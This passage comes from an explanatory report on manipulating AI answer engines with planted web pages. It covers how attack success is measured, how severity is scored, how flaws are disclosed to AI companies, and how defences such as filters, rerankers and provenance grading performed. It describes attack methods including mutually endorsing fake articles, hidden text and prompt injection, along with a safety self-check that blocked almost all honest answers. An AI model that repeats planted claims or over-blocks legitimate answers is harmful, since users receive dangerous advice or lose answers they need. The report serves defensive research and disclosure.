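where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $s$ is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $f$ is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose $s$ is 90% and $f$ is 5%. The heater test's 92% acceptance then shows up as 83%, and its 9% end-to-end rate as 13%. An attack that never works scores 5%. False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, which is the usual situation once retrieval counts.

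The formula can be solved for the true rate, which is $(\text{measured rate}-f)/(s-f)$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, with $s$ and $f$ estimated from a sample of answers that people have labelled. It works well if the judge is good. With a poor judge, $s-f$ is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small errors.

Comparing models is harder still, because a judge may grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which an attack succeeds half the time on two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real instance in the grading of biology questions.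 The judge's $s-f$ was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09, barely better than guessing, on another's. Fiedler also shows that applying one shared correction to two models can reverse their ranking with apparent confidence. Overall agreement with humans, such as the 95% in SafeSearch, can hide such differences, so people should check a sample of answers from every model in the comparison.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which one attack got a single attempt per request and its rival got 392, with one success enough to count. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, but most people ask only once. A screenshot of an engine repeating a planted claim has the same problem unless its author says how many times they asked.

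### Baselines and drift

The heater company's own product page may already say that the Norvik 40 switches off when it tips over, and the engine may repeat that without ever seeing the forum post. If it does so for 20% of questions, the tester in the worked example would observe the claim in about 27% of all answers. The post accounts for only about 7 points of that:

$$r\,(a-b)=0.10\times(0.92-0.20)\approx 0.07$$

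where $b$ is the baseline, the rate at which the claim appears without the planted page. Nimase and colleagues had to make the same correction. After the rewrite that combined all their styles, 31% of items ranked first, but 9% had ranked first before anyone edited them, and the rewrite moved only 22% there.

The baseline is almost zero for an invented brand. Luo and Chen's clean control runs imply a rate below about 1%, if the runs are treated as independent. For a real product, the tester has to measure the baseline, which is awkward on a live engine because nobody can withdraw a public page for half of the runs.

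Engines also change while a test is under way. Search companies update their indexes, moderators delete posts, and AI companies replace models, sometimes under the same product name, so a baseline from March is a poor comparison for an attack in May. Zhang and colleagues measured at one point in time and say that the stability of their results is an open question. Where possible, a tester should alternate runs with and without the planted page on the same day, and log the date and model version with each answer. Testers should also report $r$ and $a$ separately. If success falls from 9% to 2% in a month, the model may have become less likely to accept the planted content, or a moderator may have removed it, and a tester needs both rates to tell which happened.

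The test software also needs to stay the same. Nimase and colleagues scored the texts of one attack on one dataset with two scripts. The average gain was 0.43 with the script from the attack's inventors and 0.03 with Nimase and colleagues' own script, on a scale where 1 means moving from last place to first.

### How bad a false answer is

Software companies usually grade a bug with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. It asks whether an attacker can reach the bug over the internet, how complicated the attack is, whether it requires an account, and whether a user has to do something. It then asks how far the attack damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its data. In version 3.1, when the damage stays within the vulnerable system, the base score is

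$$6.42\,\big[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\big]+8.22\cdot AV\cdot AC\cdot PR\cdot UI$$

rounded up to one decimal. $C$, $I$ and $A$ stand for the three kinds of damage, and the other four terms for the four questions about access, each with a fixed number for each possible reply.

The SQL injection in the online shop, which lets a stranger read every customer's orders, scores 7.5. For comparison, one false answer says that colloidal silver heals celiac disease, as in Lasso's test, and another recommends an overpriced office chair because its seller planted a review. In both cases, the attacker needs an internet connection but no special access, a user has to ask a question, and no data leaks. If the scorer counts a false answer as a small loss of integrity, both get an illustrative, unofficial score of 4.3.

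A strict scorer could give both a 0, because the attacker has altered nothing that the engine stores. CVSS also represents success rates poorly. It offers only "low" or "high" for attack complexity, and choosing "high" because the engine seldom retrieves the page lowers the score to 3.1, whether the success rate is 9% or 0.1%. Version 4.0, from 2023, has optional fields for physical safety, but they don't change the base score.

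OWASP's newer scheme, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), builds on CVSS 4.0. The AIVSS project announced the current draft, version 0.8, in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). According to an unofficial summary, *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, it adds factors such as how independently an AI agent acts and which tools it can use. These factors would rightly raise the score of a shopping assistant that can order the chair itself, but they do little to distinguish the silver case from the chair case when the engine only writes text. Version 0.5 also listed "decision criticality" and "ethical implications", according to the security company Precize, and those are closer to what is needed to score a false answer.

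A direct estimate of harm separates the two cases better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20,000 people a month ask about each subject. The engine retrieves the chair page and changes its answer because of it 9% of the time, and one in ten of the people who see that answer buys the chair, so 180 people each waste perhaps $50. The silver page has to compete with hospital pages, so it succeeds only 0.5% of the time, and one in fifty of the people who see the changed answer acts on it. Each month, two people therefore take something that can turn their skin permanently grey, and they may give up the diet that treats their disease. The chair manipulation works 18 times as often and affects 90 times as many people, yet most assessors would want the silver answer fixed first.

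## Reporting a manipulation to the companies concerned

Suppose a dietitian finds a recipe site like the one Lasso built, but run by a company that sells colloidal silver. For two weeks the dietitian asks ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot about celiac disease, and all four sometimes answer that silver heals it. The dietitian has four companies to write to, each with its own rules about what it accepts, whereas a customer who found a bug in an online shop would write to the shop's security contact.

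A screenshot will not be enough for any of these companies. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how people report faults in AI systems and consulted the companies that receive the reports. Developers need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (a website, a developer interface or another company's product) and where the user was, since that affects which laws apply. Of these details, most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. For an answer engine, the dietitian should also give the exact questions, the number of runs, the dates and the links in each answer. The report should include a saved copy of the recipe site, because the site may change before anyone at the companies looks at it.

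### What the four companies accept

In October 2025, Google launched a reward program for AI faults. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information, steal a model's parameters or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment. The AI features in Google Search belong to the top tier, where the base reward reaches $20,000. Multipliers can raise that to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

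The silver answer is a fault in one of Google's best-rewarded products, but it does none of these things. Persistent manipulation comes closest. It would probably cover the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, because those are meant to leave a preference in the user's stored memory. The recipe site leaves nothing in anyone's account. People keep getting the false answer because the page is still on the web, which isn't part of any one victim's environment.

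A hidden command on the recipe site might not help the dietitian's case either. Both magazines report that prompt injections are out of scope, but Longpre and colleagues count three of Google's four categories of prompt attack as in scope. The most likely explanation is that Google judges an attack by its result, so an injection qualifies if it alters a victim's account but not if it only changes the wording of an answer.

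Google wants reports of bad answers, but through another channel. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) direct "content-based safety concerns" to the feedback function inside each product. They explain that it records details, such as the user's context and the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model. The announcement mentions no reward or reply for people who use the feedback function.

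An older Google program would have suited the dietitian better. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google acknowledges that such risks are often inherent to the feature and that the remedy is usually protection against exploitation at scale. This describes GEO manipulation better than any definition of a security bug. But Google moved AI issues out of the abuse program in October 2025, and it counts an issue as AI-related if interaction with a generative model is integral to it. The silver answer meets that test, since the same page in an ordinary list of results would be spam.

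OpenAI has a bounty for conventional security bugs, and in March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't meet the security standard (OpenAI, 2026). Its category for outside content covers text that reliably hijacks a user's agent, making it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The behavior must be reproducible at least half the time. The recipe site contains no instructions for an agent, so it doesn't qualify, regardless of how often it works.

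Another category covers OpenAI agents that take a potentially harmful action not listed elsewhere, provided the harm is plausible and material. A report that ChatGPT merely wrote that silver heals celiac disease is unlikely to qualify, but a report that a shopping agent acted on the claim and ordered the silver has a fair chance, even though the planted page and the model's mistake are the same.

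OpenAI may also reward unlisted flaws, case by case, if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The path to harm is direct here, since a patient reads the answer and drinks the silver. Finding a discrete remedy is harder. OpenAI could block the recipe site, but the seller could register another domain the same afternoon. Making the model more skeptical of health pages that support each other would also deal with the next site, but that is a research project rather than a discrete fix. The dietitian's best argument would be a narrow one, for instance that ChatGPT treats several articles on one domain as independent sources, if the tests support this.

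The information on Anthropic and Microsoft comes mainly from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which reviewed the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies up to August 2025 and classed both companies among nine active supporters of AI reports. Anthropic invited reports of any "model safety concerns" in Claude, which is broad enough to include dangerous health advice. It also had a paid program for model safety, open only to invited researchers. Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other company and published a severity table for AI faults. One entry covers inputs that produce "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output". A silver answer that appears in only some runs isn't deterministic, and a model repeating a page it has just read is hardly unexpected. Other entries might fit better, but the reporter would have to persuade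 Microsoft of that.

### Why companies keep false answers out of bounties

These four are more open than most. In Piao and colleagues' sample, 36% of companies had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI faults. Among the policies that did, one accepted reports of hallucination (false output) and six excluded them. Ten companies accepted reports of harmful or insecure output and 12 refused them. Nine policies mentioned unauthorized access to data, and all nine accepted reports of it.

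Some of the reasons companies gave for exclusions apply to the dietitian's report more than others. Eight companies wanted a demonstrable impact, which a false cure for a disease can have. Seven excluded behavior they expect from the model, and an answer engine is supposed to repeat what it finds. Five objected to faults they could not reproduce reliably, and two to faults that cannot be patched.

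Google has a broader objection. It told researchers that a reward program is the wrong format for content problems because such programs are meant to encourage reports of security and abuse issues and pay for them promptly. Correcting how a model treats bad sources takes long-term training, and Google's teams learn more from many reports with consistent metadata than from one well-written account. Google doesn't mention that a bounty on manipulated answers would also pay people to publish false pages, since anyone can create the fault and then report it.

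These are good reasons for not paying for each false answer, but the feedback button is a poor substitute. Google learns from it only that one user disliked one answer. The dietitian knows that the articles endorsing each other come from one seller, that four competing engines repeat them, and how often. Liu and colleagues list signs of a campaign, including abrupt changes in what an account writes about, near-identical posts on different sites and closely grouped posting times. Most of that evidence is on the sites, so a report about the answer will usually miss it.

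The exclusions also fit poorly with the harm people report. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents at AI companies and found that most concerned content safety, while the companies and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities.

### Disclosing flaws as well as vulnerabilities

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued that AI needs a reporting process like the one for security bugs, but covering a larger class of problems, which they called flaws. A flaw is any set of conditions that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not an attacker is involved. The heater comparison isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense, but both it and the silver answer are flaws as long as the engine has at least an implicit policy against giving dangerous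 advice.

Cattell and colleagues proposed that developers publish what a model is for, so that anyone reporting a flaw can show that the model fell short of that purpose, and that an independent panel settle disputes. Organizers tried this at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Participants received a document describing the model's purpose and limits, submitted reports that had to be statistically valid, and could take disagreements to the panel. The statistical requirement suits answer engines particularly well, because one bad answer in a thousand calls for a different response than one in two.

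*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and different co-authors, took the idea further. It called for standardized flaw reports, company programs with a broad scope and legal protection for reporters, and a center that would pass reports to every company affected.

A wider definition still leaves room to argue about scope, because someone has to say what the implicit policy is. Few people would defend an engine that recommends silver for celiac disease. An engine that recommends an overpriced office chair because of a planted review is a harder case, because the company could reasonably say it never promised the best chair. Longpre and colleagues concede in the later paper that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves value judgments.

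### Sending one report to many recipients

FLARE-AI is the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built partly to supply the missing center. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and they compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI faults. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Researchers who had found a problem affecting several companies usually had to fill in several forms with much the same information, and there was little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors. Seven of the 12 forms show how the dietitian's choices differ:

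| Form | What it covers | Required fields | All fields | Process for sharing reports | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content report | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, via Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI rewards | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, via HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
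| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities, any company | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents, any company | 15 | 53 | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities, any company | 7 | 19 | No | Yes |

Longpre and colleagues compared these forms before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty. Of the four company forms, only OpenAI's content report clearly covered the silver answer, but it was also the only one that had no process for sharing reports and no route to publication. The AI Incident Database would accept the report and could publish it, but it only records incidents and can't fix them.

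FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed someone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the reporter gets directions to the proper authorities. The answers determine which later fields appear. If the dietitian knows of no patient who has taken the silver, the form would presumably classify the finding as a vulnerability because a malicious person could use it, though Google and OpenAI would probably not call it one.

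The dietitian then fills in between six and about thirty fields and tags the affected products. FLARE-AI produces a file in a standard format that other organizations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the tags. The dietitian can send the file to any of dozens of AI developers, security agencies, flaw databases and coordinating bodies, or download it. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy. Several organizations have agreed to connect their own systems to FLARE-AI.

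The length of the FLARE-AI form was a compromise. Security researchers warned that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting, while companies wanted enough detail to sort reports and reproduce each flaw. In trial sessions, researchers filed reports on real flaws they had found earlier, and the designers then fixed difficulties with the form, such as missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

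The system would let the dietitian fill in one form instead of four. It wouldn't change what any recipient accepts, so Google could still classify the report as a content issue. The system's categories of recipients also leave out the company that hosts the recipe site, even though that company could do the most in the shortest time.

### CERT/CC and CVE numbers

When a software bug affects several vendors, the finder can ask the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University for help. It contacts the companies, helps them agree on a date and publishes a notice. It accepts reports about any vendor's product and lets the reporter stay anonymous. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, are a useful precedent. Most company policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them, but in April 2025 CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreak techniques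 that worked on chatbots from several companies.

A report that one recipe site fools four engines would be a weak candidate for the same treatment, because removing the site would seem to solve the problem. The dietitian would do better to report the shared weakness, such as all four engines treating articles that cite each other as independent evidence, and use the site as a demonstration. Even then, CERT/CC might decline the report, because its form covers only vulnerabilities.

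A CVE number is less likely. Each company or organization that issues the numbers covers particular products, and large software companies usually issue them for their own. Google would therefore have to agree that its own product has a vulnerability, although MITRE handles disputes. AI products can receive CVE numbers. In June 2025 Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, a weakness that let a specially written email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data. But in that case the assistant crossed a boundary that Microsoft meant it to respect, and Microsoft could restore it. Longpre and colleagues point out that machine-learning models have no clear line between exploited and unexploited states.

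A CVE number would also do little good, because only OpenAI runs ChatGPT, so customers have no version to check. A CVE would make sense for a search tool that companies install themselves if it failed to remove white text before passing a page to the model, because those companies could update it.

### When the page, the index and the model have different owners

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the owner of the faulty system. Here the silver seller owns the recipe site, so a private warning would only give the seller time to move the articles.

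The companies still have some power over whether the page reaches readers. The hosting company can take the site down if it breaks the host's terms. A search company can remove the site from its index, and the dietitian can request this by reporting the site as spam. Articles written to endorse each other probably break Google's spam policy, but the dietitian would have to report the same facts to Google twice, in a spam report about the page and in feedback about the answer. Google's action on the spam report wouldn't necessarily help ChatGPT's users, since ChatGPT sends some of its searches to outside providers. The AI company can block the site or, more slowly, train the model to weigh health sources better.

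Liu and colleagues call this division a "citation–governance gap". A publishing site reviews a post against its own rules, without considering that an answer engine may later present it as evidence, and the company running the engine does not control who may post there. Each company can therefore follow its own policy and still contribute to a false answer.

Software disclosures can also involve many parties, for instance when hundreds of products contain the same faulty component. Those vendors share a fault and usually a fix, so the main difficulty is timing. The dietitian's four kinds of recipient have different remedies, and one company's remedy can destroy another's evidence. If the host takes the site down first, OpenAI may be unable to reproduce the answer and close the report, even though an identical site would still manipulate ChatGPT's answers. With the saved copy, OpenAI's engineers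 could put the articles into a test account's search results and try to reproduce the answer. The dietitian can then tell everyone at once instead of leaving the harmful page up to preserve the evidence.

### What researchers heard back

Few outcomes of such reports have been published. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies behind all ten engines they tested, and six acknowledged receipt, which does not show whether they fixed anything. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (2025) had earlier tested seven engines, and its findings also went to the companies behind them. The paper leaves out the malicious addresses but includes the questions that led engines to them.

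The most detailed account concerns a different kind of fault, an exposed record of ChatGPT's searches. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 topics with little reliable coverage, and those pages influenced 31% of the answers they collected from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. While collecting data in autumn 2025, they noticed that ChatGPT's web page stored its internal searches, the addresses it retrieved, the ones it cited, and the output of a classifier that decided whether to search further. Any logged-in user could read this record with ordinary browser tools, and a GEO firm could use it to see exactly which searches its pages had to match.

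Guerra and colleagues reported the exposure to OpenAI, which at first classed it as informational and not as a vulnerability. After the researchers followed up with samples from different dates, OpenAI confirmed it and removed the most sensitive parts, including the classifier's results. The searches and lists of addresses remain visible on purpose, because the web page uses them to display the answer. Some internal model labels were still visible when the paper went to its publisher, and OpenAI said it was working on removing them.

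The exchange went much as it would for an ordinary bug, because OpenAI owned the record, could see it in its own browser and could delete a field. The researchers still had to argue their case further after the first reply. The planted pages did influence answers, but OpenAI has no field to delete in them, so a report about them would probably take more persistence and lead to a less definite result.

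### Embargoes on a method already for sale

An embargo gives companies time to repair a weakness before attackers learn of it. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), a study of how safety warnings can be used to control AI agents, followed this standard practice. The researchers notified the providers of every model they tested, as well as four makers of browser agents and two makers of detection tools. They sent a defence with each notice and set a ninety-day embargo, which they extend where a fix is under way. They are withholding the full attack texts until the embargo ends.

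The general method of GEO manipulation is already public. Between January 2025 and March 2026, Liu and colleagues found 13 companies advertising visibility in AI answers, at entry prices from $29 a month in the English-language market and $280 a year in the Chinese one. Most of them sell ordinary marketing, but the same work can spread a false claim, as the $14 purchase of posts about PedoSAT showed. A ninety-day embargo on the general method would therefore keep nothing from the silver seller and would mainly leave patients uninformed. In the invented example used earlier, two people a month act on the silver answer, so three months of silence would let about six more do so.

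When Zhang and colleagues published their work on poisoned research agents, they argued that people already manipulate AI search through user-written pages, that defenders need evidence about how this works, and that the weakness is structural. An embargo keeps a flaw private until it is patched, and no patch is coming for a structural weakness.

Some details are still worth withholding. Chen and colleagues released their code, harmless queries and overall results, but supply the full attack documents only on request, to people who agree not to use them on the live web. This is sensible because a finished set of mutually supporting fake pages saves an attacker more work than a general description does. The dietitian could reasonably warn patients' groups about the false claim immediately but leave out the site's address and the questions that trigger the claim. The warning should lead with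 the correction, since coverage of the hot-dog hoax seems to have helped keep it in Google's answers.

Google's rules leave room for this. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, written before the 2025 program, Google asks for reasonable notice and time to fix an issue as a condition of a reward, and sums up its attitude as "we buy bugs, not silence". That condition doesn't apply to a finding that can't earn a reward, so the dietitian has only courtesy and patients' interests to weigh.

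### Reporting duties in the European Union

European law requires some companies to report serious incidents, but these duties barely apply to the silver answer. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to report serious incidents to national authorities. General answer engines aren't on the law's list of high-risk uses. Article 55 is more relevant, because it requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to someone's health or certain other grave consequences. If a patient gave up the gluten-free diet on an engine's advice and became seriously ill, the company behind the model might have to report it. Neither article requires a company to report a finding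 with no known victim, and neither puts a duty on the dietitian.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, has a stricter timetable. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model's tendency to accept fake endorsements could be called a susceptibility. But active exploitation means that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission, whereas the silver seller published a page on its own site and the engines' crawlers collected it. Most lawyers would probably conclude that the duty does not apply, though the wording leaves some room to argue. The act also largely leaves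 out services that people use only through a website, though it covers products such as phone apps and the remote processing they depend on.

The dietitian has a firmer legal right against the company hosting the recipe site. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let anyone report illegal content and to tell people who identify themselves when reporting what they decided. Sellers in the EU generally may not claim that a food or an unapproved remedy cures a disease, so the page would probably be illegal there. AI developers asked Longpre and colleagues to include the reporter's country in FLARE-AI's form with this act in mind.

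## Repairing and retesting

A parameterized query permanently repairs the online shop's order page, but the heater comparison has no equivalent repair because every part of the answer engine worked as its makers intended.

Fixing an answer engine therefore means making it repeat false claims from planted pages less often while it still uses honest pages about as often as before. The second condition is needed because an engine that refused every question about heaters would never repeat a false claim about one. A partial fix can also look better than it is. If a repair cut acceptance of the Norvik 40 claim from 92% to 40%, the behavior would no longer meet OpenAI's condition that it reproduce at least half the time, but the engine would still mislead two in five of the parents whose search returned the page.

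### Removing or demoting the page

The forum can delete the heater comparison in a minute, which protects the users of every engine once stored copies expire. But the heater company can repost it just as quickly under another name. A search company can make a more lasting repair by ranking pages of that kind lower or dropping them from its index.

Google's spam policies cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. According to Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google used to define spam as techniques for deceiving users or manipulating its search systems "into ranking content highly". Since May 15, 2026, the definition has also included "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), the change added no new rules and only made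 explicit that the existing ones apply to AI answers.

Those rules forbid hidden text, such as white words on a white background, and cloaking, or showing search engines a different page from the one people see. They also forbid producing many low-value pages to manipulate rankings, or spreading such pages across several sites to hide the scale. Paid links count as spam unless the site marks them as paid. Placing an outsider's article on a well-regarded site mainly to benefit from its reputation also counts as spam. Lasso's ring of fake editorial articles would probably break at least one of these rules.

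The heater comparison is less clear-cut. It fits the opening definition if the company posted it to manipulate AI answers, and Google says it may act against any spam it detects. But the practices Google describes mostly involve quantity, concealment or borrowed reputation, and a single visible post involves none of these. The rule on borrowed reputation also exempts forums and other sites built for user posts. More fundamentally, the policies govern how a page gains prominence, so a page can comply with them and still give a false cut-out time.

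Google enforces the policies with automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers, who can impose a "manual action". An offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google uses reports from the public to improve its automated detection, so the dietitian's spam report might help Google catch later sites without leading it to remove this one.

Enforcement can lag well behind a new rule. PPC Land recounts that Google announced its rule on borrowed reputation in March 2024, began enforcing it by hand that May, and was still developing automatic detection in 2025. Google has worked on detecting bought links since at least 2012, and manipulated brand mentions are a newer problem. Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian account of the BBC's follow-up to the hot-dog test, reports evidence that people were still using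 exactly the same techniques after the May change. In September, Google published details of a system for detecting AI content. Montti (2026) suggests in *Google Has Deployed A New AI Spam Detector Called SAFE* that the system may be part of Google's spam updates. Such a system might miss a false comparison written by a person.

The policies apply only to Google Search, so a page that Google removes can still reach ChatGPT's users. Even in Google Search, a manual action under the rule on borrowed reputation doesn't affect results shown in the European Economic Area.

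### Filtering what the search returns

The company that runs an answer engine can also discard suspicious material from the search results before it reaches the model. Many companies already run safety filters that could do this, and *Counter-GEO-Bench* tested three such filters.

The researchers began with 1,000 questions, each with five web pages from Google. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one page per question in two ways. One version used ordinary GEO and kept every fact, while the other used the same techniques to insert a false claim, backed by invented experts or studies. The researchers discarded clumsy rewrites and checked the rest by hand, which left 247 questions. Three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 35B and Llama 4 Scout) answered them from the retrieved passages. An AI judge gave a full point when an answer asserted the false claim and half a point when the answer hedged it or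 presented it alongside the truth. With no defence, the average attack success rate on this scale was 55.7%.

Llama Guard 3, which sorts text into categories of unsafe content, lowered the rate to 52.5%, a relative cut of 5.7%. Granite Guardian, a similar filter from IBM, lowered it to 54.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Each filter removed fewer than 1% of the passages, because an invented study is not toxic and breaks no safety rule.

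The other safeguard, a self-check from Nvidia's NeMo toolkit, prompts the model to check whether the retrieved passages support its draft answer, so a claim copied from a planted page passes easily. On Qwen, the self-check blocked 12 answers when all the pages were clean and 8 when one was false. On Llama 4, it cut the attack success rate to 0.4% by blocking almost every answer, including 98.4% of those drawn from clean pages. Testing it only with attacks would have made it look like the best defence in the study.

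Granite Guardian seemed to make Llama 4's results worse, since they deteriorated on 74 questions and improved on 57. The researchers suggest that it removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim. This could happen, and it would be most dangerous on topics with little coverage, but it can't explain most of these changes. Granite Guardian removed about 17 of some 2,780 passages (0.6%), so the model's input stayed the same for at least 230 of the 247 questions. Most of the changes more likely came from variation between runs or in the judge's scoring.

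The researchers then trained a small filter, C-GEO Guard, which compares each passage with typical examples of eight kinds of manipulation, such as fake authority or a flood of reviews, and drops close matches. It cut the attack success rate to 29.2%, and answers to clean questions stayed about as accurate as before. However, the training examples came from the same instructions as the test attacks. With independently written instructions and GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the relative reduction in attack success on Qwen fell from 47% to 32%. The researchers did not test attackers who write to evade the filter.

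Yu and colleagues built SCI-Defense to protect ranked lists of products or pages by looking for signs of persuasion instead of typical examples. A language model scores each text from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, appeals to popularity, urgency, comparisons that disparage rivals, and stories that lead the reader to a verdict. In practice, a score of 0.8 or above on any one device flags the text. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings of words and for text stuffed with signs of relevance. The system moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so that sellers can appeal.

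In the revised version of their paper, Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 attacks made with CORE, the trial-and-error method. It detected 89.6% of those written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as customer reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. Of the 467 attacks that had lifted their item into the top three, it blocked 449. Paraphrasing or shortening every listing before ranking worked nearly as well against the attacks but did more harm to honest sellers. On the same queries, paraphrasing displaced 4.0% of honest items from the top three and shortening displaced 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

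SCI-Defense did much worse on informational web pages, where it caught only half of the reasoning attacks, and on pages without an argument. It flagged 70% of product descriptions with invented quotations but only 2.7% of those with invented statistics. The heater comparison contains both, so SCI-Defense might flag it for the testing engineer's quotation but probably not for the false cut-out time. The language model that scores the texts does not assess whether a claim is true, so a real engineer's quotation in an honest comparison could get the same score. Yu and colleagues also used the same 2024 model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the attacks, rank the items and score the texts, which may have made the attacks easier to recognize.

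### Weighing sources while writing

Some planted pages will get past any filter, so the company that runs the engine can also change how the model uses the pages that remain. Li and colleagues' GEO Defender does both.

The first part is a reranker, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on groups of three pages for the same question: an ordinary page, a GEO rewrite of it, and another relevant page. The reranker learns to put both untouched pages above the rewrite. Training also penalizes it for changing the order of the two untouched pages, so that demoting the rewrite doesn't disturb the rest of the ranking.

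For the second part, Li and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and gave it written notes with every question. Another model wrote the notes by comparing answers that had resisted a rewritten page with answers that had relied on one or had ignored good sources. The notes include warning signs, examples of honest pages that look suspicious, and advice on keeping enough evidence for a complete answer.

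The system was built from only 36 examples of three GEO methods and tested on 616 examples of seven. It reduced the average share of answers in which five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, used the rewritten page as support from 50.3% to 6.2%. Their use of the other pages, measured against answers with no rewritten page present, rose from 87.8% to 94.1%. A fixed prompt telling the models to scrutinize their sources was far less effective. On GPT-5.5, it reduced use of the rewritten page only from 45% to 36%, and it also reduced use of honest pages from 90% to 72%.

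The separate results for GPT-5.5 show what each part costs:

| GPT-5.5 | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written notes only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both | 5.0% | 86.7% |

Adding the notes to the reranker removed another five percentage points of attacks, but it also removed twelve points of legitimate evidence. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the subject, and for health questions it could easily do more harm than good.

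These figures concern only pages with correct facts, because Li and colleagues define a GEO attack as a rewrite that keeps the original's facts. The system learned to recognize the style of optimized pages, so a false page in a plain style might pass. A fair correction would also return an optimized page to the place its original deserved. A 6% rate of use is probably well below that, since the models answer from five of ten candidate pages. A site owner who hired a GEO firm to tidy up an accurate page could therefore end up worse off.

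### Showing provenance and retraining

An engine that can't verify a claim can at least show the user where the claim came from. If the engine noted that the only source for the Norvik 40's cut-out time is a post on an open forum, a parent would have a reason to check further.

*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could support such notes. It grades the links on a suspicious page by how accountable the publisher is and whether the link still opens. The best of six models agreed with the reference grade for 83% of links, and when it gave the lowest grade it was right 92% of the time. The system gave that grade to 69% of the 6,663 links it found on optimized-looking pages from real searches. A low grade doesn't mean the source is wrong, and an honest hobbyist who tests heaters at home would get one too. Chu and colleagues didn't test how the grades affect readers,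 so it is uncertain how many parents would act on them.

Retraining the model is the most thorough repair, because it can change how the model treats future planted pages as well as the current one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-4-Maverick responded very differently to Lasso's silver claim, which suggests that training makes a large difference. But retraining is slow and can make a model too suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted Chen and colleagues' false pages but gave no useful answer to their honest questions about OpenClaw add-ons.

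### Honest pages with the same features

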